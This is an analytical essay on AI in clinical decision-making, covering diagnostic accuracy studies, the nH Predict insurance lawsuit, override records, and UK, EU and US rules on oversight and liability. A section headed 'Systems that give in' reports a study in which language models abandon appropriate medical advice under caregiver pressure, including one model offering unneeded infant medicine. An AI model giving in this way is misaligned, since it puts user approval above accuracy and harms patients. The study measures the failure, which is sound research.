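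*A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) mentions research in which 67% of the doctors who had advised against a treatment reversed themselves after AI advised the opposite. These reversals could reflect bias, but if the AI was right, many of the doctors may have corrected a mistake. Researchers can distinguish bias from correction only if they know the right answer, and for a preference-sensitive decision they would also have to know what the patient wanted.

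Doctors can take the simple precaution of writing down their own estimate before they see the software's. Kempt and Nagel recommend something similar in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), where they worry that doctors will look at the machine's diagnosis first and adjust their own to fit. This takes a little longer and makes no sense in an emergency, but it keeps the two estimates separate enough to compare.

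### Newer AI compared with doctors

Doctors compare much less favourably with newer AI. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on several sets of cases. The most realistic set came from a Boston hospital's emergency department. The model and two senior doctors received the text of each patient's record as it stood at three moments, from arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Two other senior doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing whose they were.

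Epocrates reports that in 76 emergency cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time on arrival, when the record contained the least information, compared with 50% and 55% for the two doctors. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that on published teaching cases, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one up to 78% of the time.

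The model also scored 55 percentage points above doctors on a set of cases about what to do next. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the paper, disputes whether that gap reflects better judgement. A marking scheme that gives points for each sensible step can favour whoever lists the most steps. According to Angelo, Brodeur said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which could do more harm than good. For the frail patient, the harm from one unnecessary test could outweigh the benefit of a slightly better list of diagnoses.

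Microsoft tested its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on 56 difficult cases, with a limited budget. It reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, at 19% lower cost per case, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). But the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which probably widened the gap. In practice, they could look things up or refer the hardest cases to a specialist.

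Both results give doctors good reason to take AI seriously when it disagrees with them about a diagnosis. The studies compared the AI's answers with a known diagnosis or a marking scheme, so they did not test whether it chose what a particular patient would have wanted.

### The dispute over AI without doctors

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They predict that AI alone will do better at these tasks than doctors with or without AI, and will be ready for some real clinical work by 2030.

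Medical Economics describes three studies comparing AI with doctors or standard care. In 159 simulated consultations, evaluators rated a Google system favourably on drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 16% of a subset of 302. In the one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

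Emanuel and colleagues cite Vaccaro's analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies to explain why a doctor might make AI perform worse. They point to algorithm aversion, which leads experts to reject advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and to the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that some studies found doctors as good as AI or better.

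Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company, OpenAI and other AI businesses. This is a reason to check how far their evidence supports their claim, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), which takes the opposite view, represents doctors whose work and income are at stake.

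Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman replied to arguments of this kind in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises their case. Rodman was a senior author of the emergency department study, and both accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses. But they argue that managing a patient's care has no single correct answer, because someone must choose which risks the patient should accept. Patients often differ from those in trials or have different goals, so departing from "the technically correct answer is often good medicine". A doctor has to answer for that departure, which AI cannot do.

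The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the doctor's role in August. According to Axios, the two groups expect individual tasks to change but list human connection, clinical judgement and overseeing the technology among doctors' lasting responsibilities. The AMA's John Whyte told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* challenges how the *JAMA* essay measures quality. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, and have learned that better scores don't always make patients healthier. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how staff documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Process measures can also miss trust, communication and unintended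 harm.

The Kenyan trial is weaker evidence against the essay than it looks. The model advised clinicians, so the trial didn't test AI alone, and Emanuel and the others could blame the clinicians for the lack of benefit. Ranji's broader criticism is stronger, but doctors need the same scrutiny, since following a process doesn't prove that they help patients either.

Emanuel and the others have the stronger argument about probabilities. If a system has been more accurate than doctors in similar cases, a doctor who overrules its estimate without new facts will usually make the estimate less accurate. Being able to blame the doctor wouldn't make the doctor's estimate more accurate.

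Their case is much weaker on how to weigh outcomes. One of the five tasks is to follow guidelines, and guidelines contain value judgements. If a nodule has an 8% chance of being cancer, software that recommends a repeat scan follows the British guidelines but not the American ones, so its score would depend on which country's guidelines the test used. Neither score would show whether the advice suited the frail patient. Even if AI alone chose the recommended treatment every time, someone would still need to find out what the patient wanted.

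Parsons and Rodman are right that this choice has no single correct answer, but accountability isn't enough to make a doctor choose well. A doctor who expects blame for a missed cancer may recommend a biopsy for self-protection, even though it's the patient who risks a collapsed lung. The patient also has to live with the result, and so has a stronger claim than the doctor to choose the risk.

### How well doctors know what patients want

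Doctors can weigh the outcomes on a patient's behalf only if they know the patient's preferences, which they often misjudge. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (SUPPORT investigators, 1995) found that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation.

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) collected other examples in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*. In one study, doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the women did. Doctors also thought that 96% of those considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

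Doctors and patients can also weigh the same harms differently. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Devereaux et al., 2001) compared how many extra serious bleeds each group would accept to prevent strokes with warfarin, a blood thinner. Patients would accept about 17 per 100 people treated, and doctors about 10. A doctor who overruled software to prevent bleeding might therefore be imposing more caution than many patients want.

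These studies are old, and practice may have improved, but one of the heart patients Maris and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience. After the patient received a defibrillator, the cardiologist said not to worry any more. The patient still worried, felt ignored and asked for another cardiologist.

A doctor who overrides a system by citing the patient's preferences should therefore be able to point to something the patient said. "I know my patients" is weak evidence, and a short conversation would provide much better grounds. None of this shows that AI would judge preferences better.

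### Systems that give in

A system can also fail by abandoning good advice when someone keeps objecting. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines it with parents, pet owners and the adult children of older patients, all asking on behalf of someone else.

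The study used 450 cases built from clinical guidelines and other professional references, each with a suitable action and a worse one. A language model played the caregiver, who either asked neutral questions or kept requesting the worse action. Each conversation lasted up to five replies, and another language model judged whether the advice had become inappropriate. The table shows how often this happened in cases where the tested model had first answered a neutral question with appropriate advice.

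| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver keeps asking for the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Much of the increase in inappropriate advice came after a single follow-up. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share rose from 7% in the first reply to 42% in the second. In one conversation, it offered a parent unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who spat up, while still stating its medical objections. A doctor who tests a system with one question would miss most of these failures.

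The models seldom asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in about 13% of the replies where they first gave inappropriate advice to an older patient's son or daughter, and in about 18% of final replies where the advice had stayed appropriate. They gave in to the adult child about as readily as to the patient. An older person's own wish can be a good reason to choose a medically worse option, but a relative's wish is a much weaker one.

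The exact rates should be treated with caution. Two medical trainees who reviewed some of the conversations also found more failures when the caregiver pressed for the worse action, but they found an increase of 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 47 under the automatic judge. The simulated caregivers were unusually persistent, and the researchers did not test the strongest models available. The scoring also makes little allowance for an informed patient who chooses a medically worse option for good personal reasons.

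Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat in the children's cases. When a caregiver with a particular way of arguing pressed for the worse action, the instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57% to 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40% to 32%.

The three questions for sorting a disagreement are useful here too. If the frail patient's daughter tells a chatbot about an old scan, its estimate of the risk should change. If she reports that her father dreads hospitals, its recommendation may change, but the estimate should stay at 8%, and someone should check with him. If she only repeats that she wants a biopsy, neither the estimate nor the recommendation should change. A hospital can test its own system on all three cases before letting families use it.

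### What an override record should contain

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Many systems could record it with one click, but "doctor disagreed" is of little use to anyone who later wants to know whether the doctor or the software was right. A useful record contains:

- the system's output, its version, the threshold and the facts it received
- the doctor's own estimate, and whether the doctor made it before seeing the output
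- whether they disagreed over missing facts, the probability or how to weigh the outcomes
- what the patient wanted, in a few words, and who reported it
- what the doctor and patient decided, and how the case turned out

For the frail patient, the entry might read: "Model recommended biopsy at 8%. Doctor estimated 8% beforehand. Disagreement over weights. Patient fears another hospital stay and would accept a later diagnosis. Repeat scan in three months." The software can fill in its own output, and the doctor can add the rest in under a minute. A longer form or any penalty for overrides would discourage doctors from making them.

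The hospital also needs records of some cases where the doctor and the system agreed. Otherwise, it will never find mistakes they both made, and it won't know whether doctors ever changed a correct estimate to match the software.

### Reading override rates

An override rate by itself shows very little. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations about a yes-or-no diagnosis and gets 50 of them wrong. Two doctors each review all 1,000 and override 50, so both have an override rate of 5%. The first doctor is right in 40 of those overrides and wrong in 10, which cuts the total number of errors from 50 to 20. The second is right in 10 and wrong in 40, which raises it to 80.

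To tell these doctors apart, the hospital has to follow up all the cases, including those without a biopsy. Biopsy results usually arrive within days, but it may take two years of scans to show that an untested nodule was harmless. Counting results early could therefore make doctors who recommend biopsies look better or worse than they are.

The hospital should separately count overrides that reflect the patient's values, because the final diagnosis can't show whether they were right. If the frail patient waits and the nodule turns out to be cancer, the decision may still have been a good one. The hospital can instead ask patients whether the choice matched what they wanted. If doctors often override the same recommendation for this reason, the system's threshold or default probably needs changing. If they override it mostly because the system lacks certain facts, the developer should add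 them to its inputs.

A very low rate of disagreement can mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. If the rate falls, doctors may have learned when to trust the software or may have stopped checking it. The hospital can find out which by giving doctors a few old cases with known answers, some with deliberately wrong software outputs, and counting how many of the errors they catch.

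## Law, liability and institutional rules about who decides

A system can decide in practice even when it is advisory under hospital policy. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) call this "effective decision influence" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. A system has it when its output materially shapes which options clinicians consider, how they rank them, whether they judge a patient eligible, or which treatment they prefer.

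A model's risk score most directly determines care when it controls who is eligible for treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 20% chance of dying from a heart operation. The patient may still have good reasons to want surgery. But if only patients below a certain score get to see a surgeon, a high-risk patient can be ruled out without anyone having to justify why that risk should rule out surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues call such a score an implicit veto.

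Rules that let staff disagree with the software can also be hard to use in practice, for example if staff appraisals depend on matching the software or each disagreement takes a lot of paperwork. A hospital can look for this in its own records by checking how many high-scoring patients ever reached a surgeon, how long staff spent on each case, and what happened to colleagues who often disagreed.

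An AI system's influence on clinical decisions becomes a problem when it exceeds what the evidence for the system justifies, or when nobody is accountable for the result. Leivaditis and colleagues think that a surgeon who keeps ignoring a well-validated system without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

### nH Predict and the length-of-stay targets

An American insurance dispute shows how hard it can be to establish who decided. Many Americans receive Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some members need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a nursing home, and the plan pays only while they meet Medicare's conditions. naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

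Staff at naviHealth enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into a tool called nH Predict. It finds similar people among 6 million past patients and estimates, among other things, how many days this patient will spend in a nursing home. The output is a prediction, not a recommendation. It also can't show whether the earlier patients stayed long enough, and if many of them went home too soon, short stays will look normal.

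Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old patient who lived alone and had shattered her shoulder. The algorithm estimated a stay of 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

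Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg, and her doctor told her to keep off it for at least six weeks. The tool predicted 15 days. The insurer stopped paying a few days after those 15 days ended, and the bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that it should cover her treatment in full.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target covered all of a case manager's patients together. Under the 2023 target, if the software predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay about 101. One patient who needed an extra week would use up the allowance for 70 patients with ten-day predictions.

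Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. Only a physician could refuse payment, but case managers assembled the medical records and chose whether to press for more days or recommend a denial. If their account is right, the target affected which requests physicians saw.

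### Allegations and findings

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the companies had used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the related duty of good faith. The plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case is now about whether the company kept that promise. The court won't rule on how much care each patient needed.

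UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or safety equipment in time. About 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. The company says its roughly 122 medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

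Even on this account, the tool can affect when a patient loses coverage, because coordinators use it to help set the date on which they review whether the patient still qualifies. The company says the schedule ultimately depends on the coordinators' clinical judgement. The tool's effect on timing doesn't show that any particular denial was wrong or that the software made it.

Walter's records show that a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial, which is awkward for the company. But the director may have cited the figure without relying on it. Walter's case also dates from 2019 and involved another insurer, so it can't resolve the Minnesota case.

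In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth didn't have to produce the source code or the data. The court left the question of whether the tool decided coverage for later in the case.

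The table separates what judges or investigators have found from what is still in dispute.

| Statement | Basis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth had a 1% target for length of stay | Internal documents | naviHealth accepts that the target existed, but says it was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients' care |
| Staff risked dismissal for missing it | Former employees | UnitedHealth says it does not judge staff on this measure alone |
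| Walter and Millam should have had more care paid for | Judges' rulings on their appeals | Found, but as rulings on coverage rather than on the software |
| UnitedHealth's denials of care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool | A 2024 Senate report, cited in the March order | Reported, though other changes could have contributed |
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | The lawsuit | Denied by UnitedHealth, and the court has not ruled |

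The case is still at an early stage for its age. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, notes that the court has not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota asked both sides to propose extensions in its *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September.

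At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add the defence that customers can't sue over a rate that a regulator has approved. This could greatly affect damages, since *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the promised review process.

The plaintiffs also allege that up to 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Dinerstein (2026), in *The AIgorithm That Said No*, cautions that a reversal rate is not an error rate, and that few patients appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 50 and win 45. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 950, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%.

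Dinerstein also describes a study in which the tool reduced care after hospital by 13%, mostly by shortening long stays, without more deaths or readmissions. If so, some of the care it cut probably did little good. But counting deaths and readmissions wouldn't show whether a patient at home could reach the toilet, or whether a daughter had given up work to help.

### The Medicare and California rules

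Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions on medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, according to KFF Health News. Guidance from the Medicare agency, summarised in Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, allows software to predict a length of stay. But before a plan ends care, someone has to reassess the patient and explain in detail why the care is no longer necessary or covered.

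California went further for the insurers it regulates. SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, forbids denials based solely on AI, as West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports. Only a clinician competent to judge the case may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, according to Molina Healthcare of California's *Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage* (2024). The law may do little for people like Millam, because federal law overrides many state rules on Medicare Advantage, and it overrode most of the claims in Minnesota.

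A ban on denials based solely on AI is weak if a doctor can sign a batch of denials after spending a few seconds on each. The Medicare rule is harder to satisfy with a signature alone because it requires a new assessment of the patient and specific reasons, and a judge can later check both against the medical notes.

### The American test of independent review

American device law also depends on whether a clinician can check the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and support a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

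A program that reads CT scans for lung nodules needs FDA clearance, no matter how well it explains its results. A program that suggests follow-up from details a doctor types in might be exempt if the doctor can see which facts and guideline it used and what evidence supports that guideline. Insurers' tools such as nH Predict don't go through FDA review, even though they affect how much care patients get.

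The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026, in revised guidance called *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The single-option condition resembles Wennberg's distinction between effective care and preference-sensitive care. Software that recommends only setting a fracture could qualify, but software that recommends only a biopsy at an 8% risk shouldn't, because another scan is also reasonable. However, the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

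The test for the exemption is what the developer intends the software to do, so a hospital can't infer from it that its doctors have time to review the software's recommendations. The test also doesn't assign the decision to anyone, because the states are mostly responsible for regulating who may practise medicine. This is how Utah could set up its prescribing pilots. The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI hasn't changed the test.

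### Human oversight and automated decisions in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, most AI that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's approval is high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

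These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Under the original Act, they would have applied to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028. For systems that triage emergency patients or assess who is eligible for public healthcare, they agreed to move the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A hospital that buys software now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it makes sense to ask the developer for these controls in the contract.

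Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to make each decision. A hospital could meet it with a system that acts alone, if trained staff can watch it and step in. However, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow for health data. The patient must give explicit consent, or a law must allow the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases the patient needs suitable safeguards.

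A score can be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to answer for the automated part.

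The ruling was about credit, so it is uncertain how far it applies to medicine. Suppose a clinic sends every patient whose estimated cancer risk is below 10% for a repeat scan and calls the software advisory. If the doctors nearly always follow the number, a patient could cite the ruling to argue that the number was the decision. That argument would be much weaker if the doctors regularly discussed the options and sometimes chose differently. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so hospitals should check the current text before relying on any of its exceptions.

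### The professional's final decision in England

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with its own rules, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Strict limits remain for significant decisions that use health data. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The word "meaningful" raises much the same question as that ruling, because it is unclear whether a doctor who always agrees with the AI is meaningfully involved.

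NHS England's 2022 guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and that professional may be legally accountable for it, as Lawton and colleagues report. The patient can then question the person in charge. But that person may not have checked the AI's advice closely. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments. AI raised their accuracy from 87% to 96%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining mistakes, or between one and two in every 100 readings, even though clinicians made the final decision.

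The rule prevents software from making the final decision within the health service, but it doesn't let the doctor overrule a competent adult who refuses the biopsy.

### What patients must be told

Two UK Supreme Court cases set out what doctors must tell patients before treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a woman with diabetes faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

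The second part of that test matters most for software. A collapsed lung may be a minor worry for many people who have a biopsy, but it is plainly material to the frail patient with heart failure. A program's standard list of risks can cover what most people want to know, but the doctor must find out what this patient would want to know and is still responsible if the program leaves it out.

*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned which alternative treatments a doctor must discuss with a patient. A man died after fluid built up around his heart, and his widow argued that the cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug. The court held that a doctor has to discuss only the options the doctor considers reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgement. In the court's example, a doctor properly judges four of ten possible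 treatments to be reasonable. The doctor must tell the patient about all four, including any the doctor doesn't favour, but doesn't have to mention the other six.

A doctor who thinks a repeat scan is reasonable therefore has to mention it, even if the software shows only "biopsy". An option also doesn't become reasonable just because a program lists it. A harder problem could arise if most doctors came to rely on the same few programs, because the law would judge which options are reasonable by professional opinion that the programs had shaped.

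Neither case settles whether doctors must tell patients that AI was involved. If the AI's output is a main reason for the advice, a patient could well think this significant, so telling the patient is safer. American law varies more. Roughly half the states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while most of the others require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

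### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that making doctors responsible for the final decision could turn them into "liability sinks" who absorb the legal blame for a system designed by a company, bought by a hospital and trained on data the doctors have never seen. They compare this with self-driving software that handed control back to the driver less than a second before a crash, too late for the driver to do anything.

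The patient's lawyers have a practical reason to blame the doctor, because it is easier to show that a doctor was careless than to find the fault in a complicated program. The hospital usually pays, since an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, but the claim still succeeds only if the doctor is found to be at fault, which can do the doctor lasting harm. Doctors involved in a serious error may suffer depression or anxiety, and they can't learn much from an error that nobody can explain.

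The argument is strongest for recommendations that doctors can't examine, and weaker when a doctor had the old scan and time to look at it but didn't. Removing all liability would give doctors one less reason to check. Lawton and colleagues don't ask for that. They accept that doctors could more fairly be held responsible for decisions they understand and control, so they prefer software that informs the doctor's conversation with the patient.

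The risk of blame can also push doctors to follow AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. A doctor who thinks a frail patient needs non-standard treatment may therefore feel safer following the AI's recommendation of standard care. Participants read only short written cases, whereas real juries hear from experts.

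One alternative is to make the developer pay under product liability law, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The patient still has to prove a defect, which can require expensive experts. In England and Wales, the law dates from 1987. Lawton and colleagues explain that software sold without hardware may not count as a product at all, and that liability depends on the product as it was when supplied, so the law may not cover later updates. Developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

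The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so for years many hospitals will have some software under the old rules and some under the new. In the UK, the Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 product liability law.

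Shared insurance would avoid much of the argument about fault. Developers and clinicians would pay into a fund that compensates patients harmed by AI. Lawton and colleagues credit the idea to Smith and Fotheringham and note that it is only a proposal. Somebody would have to set each party's contribution, which is difficult without good data on how often such systems cause harm. If every developer paid the same, those with safer products would subsidise the rest. Today, a doctor who loses a case can ask the developer for a share of the damages, but has to show that the developer was also liable, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

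The hospital could also be directly liable for its own failures, such as poor training or consultations too short for anyone to check the output. This seems the fairest starting point, because the hospital chooses the software, sets the workload and can change both. But such a claim needs more evidence than a claim against one doctor. The patient has to show what the hospital should have done and that it would have prevented the harm. Good records of software versions, thresholds and overrides would help, but a hospital that fears such claims may be tempted not to keep them.

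### A role statement for one system

The law leaves much of this to the hospital, which can set out its arrangements on one page for each system. The example below is for lung nodule software in a British chest clinic. The clinic would need to adjust the numerical limits to its own caseload.

| Item | Entry for the nodule software |
|---|---|
| Goal | To estimate the probability that a nodule on a CT scan is cancer. |
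| What it omits | Other illnesses such as heart failure, how the patient feels about a biopsy or a missed cancer, the effect on people at home, and who else is waiting. |
| What it may do alone | Measure nodules and add scans to the consultant's list. It may not book, cancel or refuse a test. |
| Who decides | The patient, with the consultant named on the referral. If the patient lacks the capacity to decide, the consultant decides in the patient's best interests after speaking to the family. The hospital sets and publishes the order of priority for biopsy appointments. |
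| Right to override | Any clinician may depart from the estimate or from the guideline's 10% threshold, with one line of explanation. Nobody's pay, appraisal or targets depend on agreeing with the software. |
| What patients are told | That software estimated the risk, what the figure means in every 100 people, what it leaves out, which other options are reasonable, and how to ask for another opinion. |
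| What triggers a review | A software update, a new scanner or a change in the patients referred; a cancer that grew while a patient waited because of a low estimate; fewer than one override in 100 cases over three months; or a gap between predicted and actual cancers that chance is unlikely to explain. |
| Who can suspend it | The lead chest radiologist, on the same day and without a committee. |

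The statement's entry on overrides has to cover targets that don't mention the software. A limit on monthly biopsies or average length of stay could pressure staff to follow the software's estimates as much as a rule requiring agreement would. The statement's owner should therefore read the statement alongside the clinic's performance targets once a year.

The same person should sit in on a few appointments. If the consultant only has time to read the recommended follow-up from the screen, the entry naming the consultant as the decision-maker is false. The hospital then has to either lengthen the appointments or name the software as the decision-maker and show that it is fit for that role.
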